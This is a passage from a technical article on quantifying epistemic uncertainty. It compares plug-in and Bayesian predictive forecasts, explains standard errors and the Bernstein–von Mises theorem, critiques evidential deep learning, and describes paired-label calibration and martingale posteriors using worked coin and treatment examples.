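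*An Entropy-Energy Identity for Predictive Kullback-Leibler Regret in Infinitely Divisible Location Models* (2026) extends Aitchison's comparison to a wider family of models in which the parameter only shifts the distribution. Aslan reports that in 1996 Fumiyasu Komaki showed how to improve plug-in predictions based on efficient estimates in curved exponential families, a broad class of smooth models. The improved predictions agree with the Bayesian ones in large samples. Komaki proved in 2001 that when the mean has three or more coordinates, another prior gives a lower expected loss than the flat prior for every θ.

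The plug-in disadvantage can be larger in models with very many parameters. Mukherjee and Johnstone (2012), in *Exact minimax estimation of the predictive density in sparse Gaussian models*, consider a long vector of means in which the fraction that differ from zero shrinks toward zero as the vector grows. In the limit, the worst-case excess loss of the best plug-in forecast is 1 + m/n times that of the best forecast of any kind, where n is the number of observations and m the number of outcomes predicted. With 10 observations, the excess loss is 10% higher for one outcome and eleven times as high for 100. Choosing the variances of the normal forecasts freely does not help, because the best forecasts in this problem are not normal.

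Averaging over test inputs can also hide large errors. In a regression example from Franc and Paplham, the inputs x follow a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is a straight-line function of x plus noise with known variance 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)². With a typical sample of ten points, the excess loss of the plug-in prediction is about 0.05 nats at x = 0 but about 75 nats at x = −8. The noise is smallest at −8, but the fitted line is very uncertain there because the data lie near 0. Test inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training inputs almost never fall that far from 0, so the average loss stays low.

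This matters for a predictor that may decline to answer. Suppose it abstains wherever the expected squared error under the fitted model exceeds 1. It would abstain near x = 0, where the noise variance is 2.66, and answer for x between about −12.7 and −3.3, where it has almost no data.

### A policy for a thousand people

Suppose the ten observations are ten patients' gains from a treatment. The average gain is 0.3, and individual gains have a known standard deviation of 1. A health service is deciding whether to give the treatment to 1,000 more patients and wants to forecast their average gain.

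The plug-in prediction for this average has a standard deviation of √(1/1000), or 0.032, while the Bayesian prediction has one of √(1/1000 + 1/10), or 0.318. Nearly all of the Bayesian figure comes from uncertainty about θ, which only a larger trial would reduce, however many people the policy covers.

| Forecast | Plug-in | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, one patient's gain | 1.000 | 1.049 |
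| Probability that one patient's gain is negative | 0.382 | 0.387 |
| Standard deviation, average gain of 1,000 patients | 0.032 | 0.318 |
| Probability that the average gain is negative | about 10⁻²¹ | 0.17 |

The two forecasts hardly differ for one patient, but they could lead to opposite decisions about the policy. According to the plug-in prediction, harm on average is practically impossible, so a second trial would be a waste of money. The Bayesian forecast puts the chance of such harm at about one in six, which could easily justify a second trial.

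The intervals show the same contrast. Over repeated datasets, the plug-in 95% interval would contain a single patient's gain 93.8% of the time, close to the nominal 95%. The plug-in interval for the average of 1,000 patients would contain the true average only 15% of the time. With a flat prior, the Bayesian intervals contain the outcome exactly 95% of the time in both cases, for any θ. Someone who checked only the intervals for individual patients would find little wrong with the plug-in prediction.

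### Standard errors

Statisticians routinely report standard errors with maximum likelihood estimates, which seems to contradict the claim that the method does not measure epistemic uncertainty. Efron and Hastie, in *Computer Age Statistical Inference*, call it surprising and crucial that the data used to compute an estimate can also be used to assess its accuracy. In the treatment example, the standard error of the average is 1/√10, or 0.316. Adding its square to the plug-in variance for the next 1,000 patients and taking the square root gives exactly the Bayesian standard deviation of 0.318.

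The general recipe uses the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. As Strimmer Lab's *Observed Fisher information* explains, a flat peak leaves the parameter poorly determined, while a sharp one determines it closely. For a single parameter, the standard error is

SE = 1/√(n I(θ̂))

A coin toss has Fisher information 1/(θ(1 − θ)). After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the estimate of θ is 0.7, and the information there is 4.76 per toss, or 47.6 in total. The standard error is therefore 1/√47.6 = 0.145. The posterior standard deviation under a uniform prior is 0.131. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, both are 0.0145.

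The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains this agreement. In a regular model, with a prior density that is positive and continuous, the posterior approaches a normal distribution as n grows:

p(θ | data) ≈ N(θ̂, I(θ̂)⁻¹/n)

*On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) gives the theorem in this form. The approximation holds in total variation, so the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event tends to zero. The prior's influence vanishes because the log-likelihood grows in proportion to n while the log-prior stays fixed. The errors of maximum likelihood over repeated datasets have the same limiting covariance as the posterior, so a 95% posterior region also becomes a 95% confidence region, which contains the true parameter in about 95% of those datasets.

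Laplace had the idea behind the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, and *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2019) credits Joseph Doob with the first rigorous proof, in 1949. According to *A Bernstein-von Mises Theorem for Generalized Fiducial Distributions* (2024), Lucien Le Cam and others later proved versions under the same regularity conditions that make maximum likelihood estimates approximately normal. The theorem also holds when the normal approximation is centered at another estimator with the same limiting distribution as the maximum likelihood estimate. For large samples from smooth models, a Bayesian posterior therefore gives almost the same inferences as an efficient estimate with its standard error, as *Semiparametric posterior limits* (2013) points out.

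The objection is therefore right that a statistician can compute a standard error when using maximum likelihood, but the fitted predictor alone is not enough to compute it. Suppose one trial has 10 patients and another has 1,000, and both find an average gain of 0.3. The two fitted predictors are the same normal distribution, with mean 0.3 and variance 1, so they make the same predictions about future patients. The standard errors, however, are 0.316 and 0.032. To compute them, a statistician needs the number of patients and the family of distributions from which the predictor came, which determines the information per patient. Neither can be determined from the fitted distribution alone.

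This information is easy to obtain with a textbook model and the original data, but it can be harder to obtain with a machine learning system. Wang and Holmes mention automated systems that tune and combine many models, as well as algorithms that companies offer only as a black-box service. A user of such a service may receive accurate forecasts but have no likelihood to differentiate.

### When standard errors fail

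The Bernstein–von Mises theorem concerns large samples, and its approximation can be poor in small ones. If all ten tosses of a coin land heads, the estimated information is infinite, so the standard error is zero. The usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, shrinks to the single value 1. With a uniform prior, the middle 95% of the posterior runs from 0.72 to 0.998. If the coin's true probability of heads is 0.9, ten heads in a row come up about 35% of the time, and the usual interval contains the true probability in only 65% of sets of ten tosses.

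A wrong model causes a different problem, which more data do not solve. Suppose the treatment gains have a standard deviation of 2, but the model still assumes 1. The average of ten gains then has a true standard error of 0.632, while the formula gives 0.316, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only 67% of the time. *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* notes that the theorem does not require a correct model, so the posterior still becomes normal, but here with half the right width. Bayesian and maximum likelihood error bars can therefore agree when both are wrong.

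Standard errors can also fail when the number of parameters grows with the data. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described a classic case in 1948. Suppose a laboratory measures each of 1,000 objects twice, and the measurement errors all have the same unknown variance. The model has 1,001 parameters, which are the mean for each object and the common variance. Maximum likelihood estimates each object's mean as the midpoint of its two measurements, and the squared deviations from that midpoint are on average half as large as those from the true mean. If the true variance is 1, the estimate will therefore be close to 0.5, and the Fisher information gives a standard error of about 0.016. Measuring more objects would shrink the standard error, but the estimate would stay close to 0.5.

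In an overparameterized model, the Fisher information may not have an inverse. Suppose the forecast is a normal distribution with unit variance and mean a + b, where a and b are unknown. Raising a by 5 and lowering b by 5 changes no forecast, so the likelihood is flat in that direction. Neither a nor b has a finite standard error, but the standard error of their sum is still 1/√n. Neural networks have the same problem on a larger scale, because many settings of the weights give the same prediction function. Wang and Holmes therefore suggest measuring only the parameter differences that affect predictions. The curvature can still be useful, and the Laplace approximation for neural networks, discussed later, uses it.

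### The fitted predictor and the estimation rule

"Maximum likelihood" can refer to the fitted predictor, such as the normal distribution with mean 0.3 and variance 1, or to the estimation rule that turns any dataset into an estimate. The fitted predictor does not indicate how far its mean may be from the true mean. The rule can be run again on a larger dataset to show how much the estimate would change.

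For the normal mean, a new observation y moves the estimate by (y − x̄)/(n + 1). If y is one unit above the current average x̄, the estimate rises by 0.091 after 10 earlier observations but by only 0.001 after 1,000. Someone who can rerun the rule with one extra observation can therefore work out the sample size, and from it the standard error, without seeing a likelihood.

Dawid notes that a plug-in forecasting system "requires re-estimating θ with each new observation". As with the coin, this updating implies a joint prediction. If we fit θ to ten observations and keep it fixed, the predicted covariance between the next two outcomes is 0. If we refit after the first of those outcomes, the covariance is 1/11, or 0.091. The Bayesian covariance is 0.100, which is the posterior variance of θ.

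Refitting removes almost all of the plug-in forecast's disadvantage in joint log loss. Over the next 100 outcomes, its expected excess loss falls from 5.0 to 1.22 nats, compared with 1.20 for the Bayesian forecast. Over the next 1,000, it falls from 50 to 2.33, compared with 2.31. The difference between the refitted and Bayesian forecasts never exceeds 0.026 nats for a sequence of any length.

Grünwald and Kotłowski describe the same pattern for a broad range of models. If the model is correct and has k parameters, the total excess log loss of maximum likelihood, updated after each observation, grows as (k/2) ln n, the same rate as for Bayesian forecasts. For squared prediction errors, Skouras and Dawid (1998) proved in *On efficient point prediction systems* that any two efficient forecasting systems eventually make the same predictions. Their analysis covers both Bayesian averages and plug-in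 estimates. These results apply to forecasts that are updated as data arrive, not to a predictor fitted once and then left unchanged.

The equivalence also fails when the data vary more than the model assumes. Refitted maximum likelihood then predicts worse than the Bayesian forecast. In the one-parameter models that Grünwald and Kotłowski study, its total loss relative to the best distribution in the model grows at a rate proportional to the true variance divided by the assumed variance. If treatment gains have a true standard deviation of 2 and the model assumes 1, the loss grows at four times the Bayesian rate. They prove that other rules that always forecast with a single member of the model can do just as badly. Modifying the forecast slightly, so that it lies just outside the model, restores the Bayesian rate.

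The rule shows how the estimate responds to data, so it may be enough to recover a distribution over parameters without a prior or a formula for the Fisher information. One approach is to draw imaginary observations from the current forecast, update the estimate after each one, and repeat the process many times. For the normal mean with ten real observations, the final estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.308, close to the posterior's 0.316. *Asymptotics for parametric martingale posteriors* (2024) proves that, for a class of parametric update rules under regularity conditions, the inverse Fisher information also determines this spread in large samples.

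This works only if the algorithm uses the data well. If an algorithm always returns 0, its estimate never changes, so the simulation would show no uncertainty. Such an algorithm can be close to optimal at one sample size. With the ten observations and τ = 0.1 above, its excess loss was 0.005 nats, and the lowest achievable was 0.0045. But its error would stay the same as the data accumulated, while a good estimator's error would shrink toward zero. The recovery theorem of Wang and Holmes therefore requires the algorithm to remain nearly optimal at the larger sample sizes that the simulation reaches.

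## Why changing the training loss does not supply the missing uncertainty, and what paired labels add

Since a maximum likelihood fit returns only one forecast, an obvious remedy is to train a second-order predictor, a network that outputs a distribution over forecasts. For the coin that showed 7 heads in 10 tosses, an ordinary predictor might output 0.667, while a second-order predictor might output Beta(8, 4), whose width represents uncertainty about that forecast. With more than two classes, the usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to several probabilities that sum to 1 and has one positive parameter per class. Dividing the parameters by their total gives the average forecast. The total works like a number of observations, so a larger total means a narrower distribution.

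Evidential deep learning is the best-known family of second-order predictors. A network takes an input, such as an image, and outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution in a single pass. According to *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024), proponents claim that the method needs less computation than an ensemble or posterior sampling, is good at detecting inputs unlike the training data, and separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

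*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) examines whether minimizing a loss on ordinary training data, with a single label for each input, can produce a distribution of the right width.

### Why the loss favors certainty

A simple second-order loss averages an ordinary loss ℓ over the reported distribution Q:

L(Q, y) = E[ℓ(θ, y)], with θ drawn from Q

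Log loss is convex, so by Jensen's inequality this average is never lower than the loss of the average forecast. Moving all of Q's probability to its mean therefore never raises the loss. On the ten tosses with 7 heads, Beta(8, 4) has an average loss of 0.655 nats per toss. Putting all the probability at its mean, 2/3, reduces the loss to 0.613, and putting it all at 0.7 gives 0.611, the lowest possible. The loss is lowest when Q expresses complete certainty that the chance of heads equals the observed frequency, whether the coin has been tossed ten times or a thousand.

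Other methods average the forecasts before computing the loss, as Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) explain in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* For class labels, this loss depends only on the mean of Q, so all distributions with a mean of 0.7 score the same, and the labels don't determine the width of Q.

Evidential methods usually add a penalty for certainty, λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the uniform distribution. This looks Bayesian, and for one observation with log loss and λ = 1, the minimizer is exactly the posterior under a uniform prior. But training applies the penalty again for every example. For the coin, if f is the observed frequency of heads, the best output is

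Q = Beta(1 + f/λ, 1 + (1 − f)/λ)

The number of tosses does not appear in this formula. With λ = 0.1 and f = 0.7, the output is Beta(8, 4), which is the correct posterior after 7 heads in 10 tosses. The output is still Beta(8, 4) after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, when the correct posterior is nine times narrower. To get the correct posterior every time, we would have to set λ to 1/n, where n is the number of tosses. Bengs and colleagues point out that if the penalty shrinks with the sample size, someone is controlling the uncertainty from outside. In a network, moreover, nobody knows how many training images should count as observations of a new one.

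Shen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Several evidential losses, proposed for different reasons, are equivalent, and their target distribution depends on the true label probabilities and λ, but not on the size of the training set.

Bengs and colleagues set two minimal requirements for a second-order loss. The expected uncertainty should fall as data accumulate, and in the limit all the probability should concentrate at the true value. They prove that the loss without a penalty fails. With a penalty, too small a λ violates the first requirement and too large a λ violates the second. Their proofs leave open whether an intermediate λ could work. For the coin with log loss, no fixed positive λ works, because the formula above shows that the width does not shrink to zero.

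They also simulated coins using the Brier score, a squared error on probabilities. For a fair coin, the entropy of the output was 4.87 bits both after 1,000 tosses with λ = 0.1 and after 100,000 tosses with λ = 10. On this scale, 0 means certainty and 9.97 means a uniform distribution. The output did narrow with more tosses here, as it would if the penalty counted once for the whole dataset, but λ determined how many tosses a given width corresponded to.

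### No loss on single outcomes can do better

These results concern particular losses, so a better-designed loss might still work. For ordinary forecasts, a loss is a proper scoring rule if forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected loss. Log loss and the Brier score are strictly proper. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for a second-order loss with the same property.

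Suppose a forecaster's belief about a coin is the distribution Q, with mean m, and the forecaster reports some distribution R. The expected loss is

S(R, Q) = m L(R, heads) + (1 − m) L(R, tails)

The expected loss of a report depends on Q only through its mean. The sure forecaster and the all-or-nothing forecaster described earlier both have a mean of 2/3, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. A strictly proper loss would need a different best report for each, so no such loss exists.

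Bengs and colleagues state a stronger theorem for class labels, that under certain conditions a second-order loss cannot even be proper. As worded, this claim is too strong, because the Brier score of R's mean meets their first condition and an honest report always minimizes it. But every other report with the same mean also minimizes it, so this loss gives no incentive to report the right width.

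They trace the problem to the data. To score a distribution over probabilities, we would need to observe probabilities, but we only observe labels. Each input also has just one true distribution, so there is no sample of distributions to learn from. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and requires a prior.

### Evidential learning as a heuristic

Defenders of evidential methods mostly accept the theory but argue that the methods are still useful. For example, *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses evidential learning to model clicks on ranked results, concedes that its training does not converge on a distribution of the right shape. It treats the learned distribution as a reasonable proxy for uncertainty, and uses an entropy penalty and early stopping to keep it from collapsing to a single point.

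This defense is plausible for tasks that only require ranking inputs by uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues note that detecting unfamiliar inputs and choosing examples to label need only relative uncertainty. A detector can work well if unfamiliar images get wider distributions than familiar ones, even if every width is wrong by a factor of ten. Shen and colleagues interpret the success of evidential methods this way, describing them as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. They got better results by training an evidential network to imitate models fitted to resampled data, though this took more computation.

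Papers since 2025 have found further problems with evidential methods and proposed repairs. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that the training gradient vanishes on examples where a network has no evidence for any class, so the network cannot learn from the examples where learning is most needed. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) states that evidential methods lack a rigorous link to epistemic uncertainty and that their uncertainty estimates can increase with more data.

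Ni and colleagues propose an alternative based on possibility theory, which gives the most plausible value a score of 1 and does not require the scores to add up to 1. Each possible forecast gets the score of the most plausible network that would produce it, and a second-order predictor learns to approximate these scores. They report results as good as or better than those of other second-order predictors on several kinds of task, including detecting distribution shift and estimating uncertainty in language models. But because the method still trains on one label per input, and its loss includes a penalty whose weight the user sets, these results do not establish that the widths of its uncertainty estimates are right.

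### Is a calibrated forecast enough?

Another response is that nobody needs the width. A predictor is calibrated if outcomes occur as often as it forecasts. For example, a coin lands heads in two thirds of the cases where the forecast was 2/3. Someone who chooses an action from a calibrated forecast alone cannot do better than to treat it as the true probability. Jessica Hullman explains in the statistics blog post *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty* (2024) that calibration in this sense "resolves" epistemic uncertainty.

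Hullman still finds the argument unsatisfying because a calibrated forecast does not summarize what is known. A Bayesian can reduce a distribution over probabilities to a single number but does not have to, and the full distribution helps people communicate their beliefs and find out why a model failed. Hullman concedes that keeping the full distribution is hard to defend if expected loss is the only standard, because a point estimate is then enough.

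The calibration argument is right about decisions that depend on the forecast alone, but calibration does not show whether a better forecast is possible. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that looks at X-rays and predicts a 50% probability that a bone needs a cast. The scans with this forecast may all be ambiguous. Or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it is not, but the model cannot tell them apart. The forecast is calibrated in both cases, but a better model would help only in the second.

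With one label per scan, half the labels are yes and half are no, whether the scans are ambiguous or clear. If two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree on about half of the scans when the scans are ambiguous, and on none when they are clear.

A method called direct epistemic uncertainty prediction can use repeated outcomes in a similar way. Bengs and colleagues describe its aim as training a second model to predict the excess loss, which is the predictor's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor. We can estimate the predictor's loss from held-out data, but the best possible loss depends on the noise. For numerical outcomes, the method can learn the noise from the squared difference between two outcomes for the same input. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and the forecast is 0.7. The expected squared error is 0.25, and half the expected squared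 difference between two tosses is 0.24. The remaining 0.01 is the squared error of the forecast probability, (0.7 − 0.6)².

### Predicting two responses

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to predict pairs of independent responses to the same input. The model predicts one response, then predicts the other after seeing the first. If its predictions matched the true distribution, seeing the first response would not change its prediction of the second, because the two are independent. The paper calls any such change "cheating" and uses its size to measure the model's epistemic uncertainty.

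Let p(y | x) be the true probability of response y to input x, and let p̂ be the model's forecast. Consider the group of inputs that the model does not distinguish from x. The two responses are independent for any one input, so the probability of the pair (a, b) across the group is the average of p(a | X) p(b | X). Subtracting the product of the separate averages leaves a covariance:

p̂(a, b | x) − p̂(a | x) p̂(b | x) = Cov[p(a | X), p(b | X)], with X drawn from the group

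If a and b are the same response y, this becomes the variance of the true probability around the forecast:

V(y | x) = p̂(y | x) [p̂(y again | y, x) − p̂(y | x)]

For the ambiguous X-rays, a first "yes" leaves the forecast at 0.5, so V is 0. For the clear ones, a first "yes" raises the forecast to 1, so V = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

This is the same covariance that measured epistemic uncertainty for the coin, but there it came from a prior, and here the model learns it from data. Suppose each input is a record of ten tosses of a different coin, and the coins' biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This distribution of biases takes the place of the prior. If we train a model on two further tosses of each coin and it becomes calibrated, its covariance for records with 7 heads will be 0.017, the variance of Beta(8, 4).

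The identity has two main conditions. First, the two responses must be independent draws from the true distribution for that input. If the second doctor sees the first doctor's opinion and tends to agree, the extra agreement will be mistaken for epistemic uncertainty. Second, the model must be calibrated for pairs, meaning that each pair of responses occurs as often as the model predicts. Ordinary training with log loss on pairs encourages this, given enough data and a flexible enough network.

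Johnson and colleagues thus measure something slightly different from the spread of a posterior. V includes ignorance that arises because the network is too small or poorly trained, which more data alone might not reduce. But V can miss an error in the average. A model trained on pairs of tosses from a single coin would learn that the tosses are independent and give V = 0, even if its estimate of 0.7 were wrong. The theorem does not apply to such a model because it is not calibrated.

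Held-out pairs can reveal this kind of error too. For a response coded 0 or 1,

E[(Y₁ − p̂)(Y₂ − p̂) | x] = (p − p̂)²

Because the noise in the two responses is independent, it cancels on average in this product, leaving only the squared error of the forecast. Johnson and colleagues use the product to correct poor variance estimates and build confidence intervals for the true probability, without assumptions about how that probability depends on the input. Single labels alone are not enough to construct such intervals with a useful width. The guarantee holds on average over inputs, not for each one, and the intervals can be wide. For a calibrated model, the 95% interval extends √(V/0.05) on either side of the forecast, which is 0.045 if V = 0.0001 but 0.58 if V = 0.017.

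### Tests on photographs and digits of π

The main experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each sorted into one of ten classes by at least 50 people. With so many labels, the share of people who chose each class is close to the true probability, so Johnson and colleagues could compare each method's estimated variance with its actual squared error. They first trained all the models on another set of photographs with three labels each, then used half of CIFAR-10H for further training and tuning and the other half for testing. Their own method received two labels per image as a pair, while the other methods received the same two labels as separate examples.

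| Method | Estimated variance | Actual squared error | Calibration error of the estimate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, assuming one correct label per image | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.076 | 93.9% |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 94.9% |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.377 | 88.5% |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.056 | 93.4% |
| SNGP, a network with an approximate Gaussian process output | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 94.9% |
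| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 93.6% |
| Pair prediction, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 | 94.9% |

The first three numerical columns are sums over the ten classes. Pair prediction gave the best variance estimates without reducing accuracy. The ensemble's actual error was almost four times its estimate. The evidential network did worst, though part of its large error came from fitting the labels poorly, and the tuning aimed at accurate predictions rather than accurate variances.

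In a harder version, Johnson and colleagues added classes and scrambled the central pixels. The ensemble's actual error rose from 0.053 to 0.148, but its estimate stayed at 0.014. Pair prediction with SNGP estimated 0.153, and its actual error was 0.150. An ensemble's estimate comes from the disagreement among its members, so it is too low when they agree because they all miss the same pattern.

Models trained on pair prediction sometimes overfitted the small dataset and returned negative variances. A calibrated model cannot return a negative variance, so the training included a penalty for doing so.

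The method also works when there are too many possible responses to list. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about digits of π, such as "That's an even number". They measured its confidence in a statement by dividing the probability it first gave the statement by the probability it gave when the same statement was supplied as the first response. This division corrects for the many true ways to describe a digit. For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, its confidence was 0.53 that the digit was even and 0.07 that it was spelled T-H-R-E-E. These are close to the one-half and one-tenth expected from guessing.

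If the model is calibrated, the share of false statements is at most one minus the average confidence. The test results mostly stayed within this limit, and filtering by confidence kept more statements, with fewer errors, than ranking by probability did. But the confidence occasionally exceeded 1, which should be impossible, and rarely reached around 10,000, usually because the first response was malformed. Calibration over all pairs of sentences is harder than calibration over ten classes.

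### From two labels to k

Two labels per input are enough to estimate the variance of the true probabilities within a group, but not their whole distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to k independent labels per input. They call a second-order predictor higher-order calibrated if the distribution it reports matches the mixture of true distributions across each group of inputs that it treats alike. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then equals the average true noise in the group, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty equals the average divergence of the true distributions from their mean. Both results hold without assumptions about the data.

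We can't check this property directly because we can't observe the true distributions. With k labels per input, we can check a weaker property called kth-order calibration, which requires the model to predict correctly how often each combination of k labels occurs. For yes-or-no labels, this determines the first k moments of the mixture, for the same reason that runs of k tosses do. Two labels per input are therefore enough to split uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts if we measure it by variance, but splitting entropy takes more labels.

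As k grows, kth-order calibration approaches the full property. The remaining gap is at most the number of classes divided by 2√k, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 2. This bound is 0.1 with two classes and 100 labels per input, but 0.71 with ten classes and 50 labels, which is too loose to be very informative.

Ahdritz and colleagues' method works on an existing model without retraining. They group inputs by the model's forecast, collect k labels for each input in a sample from each group, and report the observed mixture of label frequencies. They tested this on an image classifier, using half of CIFAR-10H for calibration and half for testing. The estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as k increased, and going beyond k = 2 clearly helped. The images with the largest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects that were closely cropped or at odd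 angles, which people recognized easily. Those with the largest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures on which people disagreed.

### The cost of repeated labels

Getting this information requires several independent labels for the same input, and may also require many inputs. For a yes-or-no question, the theorem of Ahdritz and colleagues guarantees that about 1,000 inputs with two labels each are enough to estimate the mixture in one group to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. That number grows quickly, to about 8,200 inputs for ten classes with two labels each, and about 13 million for ten classes with ten labels each. These are worst-case guarantees, and 5,000 images were enough for all the groups in the experiment together.

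Repeated labels are easiest to get when people provide them, or when a small model learns from a larger one that can answer the same question many times. Johnson and colleagues suggest that for large models, collecting pairs for fine-tuning may be easier than changing the architecture. However, the labels reflect the judgments of whoever produces them. If every doctor makes the same mistake about a certain kind of fracture, a model that predicts the doctors perfectly will have zero epistemic uncertainty and still make that mistake.

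Some outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers from an illness, happen only once. We cannot rerun the illness to get a second independent outcome. As with one label per X-ray, we then cannot separate chance from ignorance using the data unless we add assumptions about how the probability of recovery varies from patient to patient.

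## Martingale posteriors: recovering parameter uncertainty by simulating the missing data

Besides collecting repeated labels, we can learn how outcomes depend on each other by watching how a predictor updates, which requires no extra data. Suppose a town has 100 voters, and 7 of the 10 who have answered a poll support the mayor. The pollster is uncertain about the mayor's share only because 90 voters have not answered. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) apply this reasoning to parameters in general in *Martingale posterior distributions*. A coin's chance of heads is the share of heads in an endless series of tosses, so our uncertainty about it comes from the tosses we have not seen. They propose simulating the missing observations with a predictor, computing the parameter from the completed data, and repeating this many times. The variation among the results measures the uncertainty about the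 parameter.

### Doob's theorem

The justification comes from a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. Suppose someone draws θ from a prior and then draws observations Y₁, Y₂, … independently from the distribution with that θ. Let m_N be the posterior mean after N observations:

m_N = E[θ | Y₁, …, Y_N]

Doob proved that m_N converges to θ with probability 1. The sequence of posterior means is a martingale, a random sequence whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value:

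E[m_N | Y₁, …, Y_{N−1}] = m_{N−1}

Martingales of this kind always converge to a limit. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2022) explain in a later version of the paper that this limit is θ itself only if the model is identifiable, meaning that different parameter values give different distributions. Otherwise, some values would be indistinguishable even with infinitely many observations.

The theorem also applies after we have seen data, with the posterior in place of the prior. There are then two ways to generate the future observations. We can draw θ from the posterior and generate every observation from that θ. Or we can draw one observation at a time from the posterior predictive distribution, updating it after each draw. Both give the same probability to any future sequence:

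p(yₙ₊₁ | y₁, …, yₙ) × … × p(y_N | y₁, …, y_{N−1}) = ∫ p(yₙ₊₁ | θ) × … × p(y_N | θ) p(θ | y₁, …, yₙ) dθ

With the first method, m_N converges to the θ that we drew, so its limit follows the posterior. But m_N depends only on the observations, and these have the same distribution under both methods. So the limit also follows the posterior under the second method, even though we never drew a θ.

Fong and colleagues illustrate this with ten observations from a normal distribution with variance 1. With a standard normal prior for the mean, the posterior has mean 1.84 and variance 1/11. They simulated 1,000 further observations in each run, and the final posterior means had almost exactly this distribution. Shirvaikar, Walker and Holmes (2025), in *Predictive model selection and uncertainty*, plot two variances for this example as the simulation proceeds. The variance of the posterior means across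 runs grows, while the posterior variance within each run shrinks.

| Simulated observations | Variance of the posterior means across runs | Posterior variance within a run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0909 |
| 10 | 0.0433 | 0.0476 |
| 100 | 0.0819 | 0.0090 |
| 1,000 | 0.0899 | 0.0010 |

By the law of total variance, each row adds up to 1/11. Simulation gradually turns uncertainty about θ into visible differences between runs.

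### Predictive resampling

Fong and colleagues then drop the requirement that the forecasts come from a prior and a likelihood. Their algorithm, predictive resampling, works with any predictor that can update:

1. Fit the predictor to the n real observations.
2. Draw the next observation from the predictor's current forecast.
3. Update the predictor as if that observation were real.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are N observations in total, with N much larger than n.
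5. Compute the parameter from the completed dataset and record it.
6. Go back to the predictor fitted to the real data, and run steps 2 to 5 again, many times.

The martingale posterior is the distribution of the recorded values in the limit of large N. If the predictor is exactly Bayesian and the recorded quantity is the model's parameter, the martingale posterior is the ordinary posterior.

All the spread comes from step 3. If we kept the forecast for the coin fixed at 0.7, the share of heads would converge to 0.7 in every run.

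The recorded quantity can be anything we could compute from the whole population, such as a median, even if it isn't a parameter of the predictor. The runs are independent, so we can carry them out in parallel. By contrast, Markov chain Monte Carlo, the usual way to sample from a complicated posterior, takes a long random walk through the parameter values and produces correlated samples.

Shirvaikar and colleagues also use the algorithm to choose between models. In their example, 168 of 300 people prefer oranges to apples, and they test whether the population is evenly split. After each simulated answer, they choose between a model with an even split and one with an unrestricted share, using a criterion that rewards fit and penalizes free parameters. They then draw the next answer from the chosen model. The final probability of an even split was 76.9%. A standard Bayesian calculation, with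 equal prior odds and a uniform prior on the unrestricted share, gives 61.6%.

### The coin as an urn

For the coin that showed 7 heads in 10 tosses, the simplest predictor is the maximum likelihood plug-in, which uses the running frequency of heads as the probability that the next toss is heads. The first simulated toss is therefore heads with probability 7/10. After a head the forecast rises to 8/11, and after a tail it falls to 7/11.

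This is the same process as a Pólya urn. The urn starts with 7 white balls and 3 red balls, and each step draws one at random and returns it with another of the same color. The share of white balls settles on a different value in each run, and these values follow a Beta(7, 3) distribution, which has a mean of 0.7, a standard deviation of 0.138, and a middle 95% from about 0.40 to 0.93. The posterior under a uniform prior is Beta(8, 4), with a standard deviation of 0.131, and the usual standard error is 0.145. Updating the plug-in predictor on its own simulated tosses therefore recovers about the right amount of uncertainty.

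We can also calculate how far the simulation must run. Once the total number of tosses reaches N, the variance of the frequency across runs is

Var(θ_N | data) = (0.21/11)(1 − 10/N)

The standard deviation is 0.131 with N = 100 and 0.1375 with N = 1,000. *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026) uses N = 10n throughout. For the coin, this choice would leave out a tenth of the variance and make the standard deviation about 5% too small. Stopping at N = 100 is exactly right for the town with 100 voters, because the town has no more voters.

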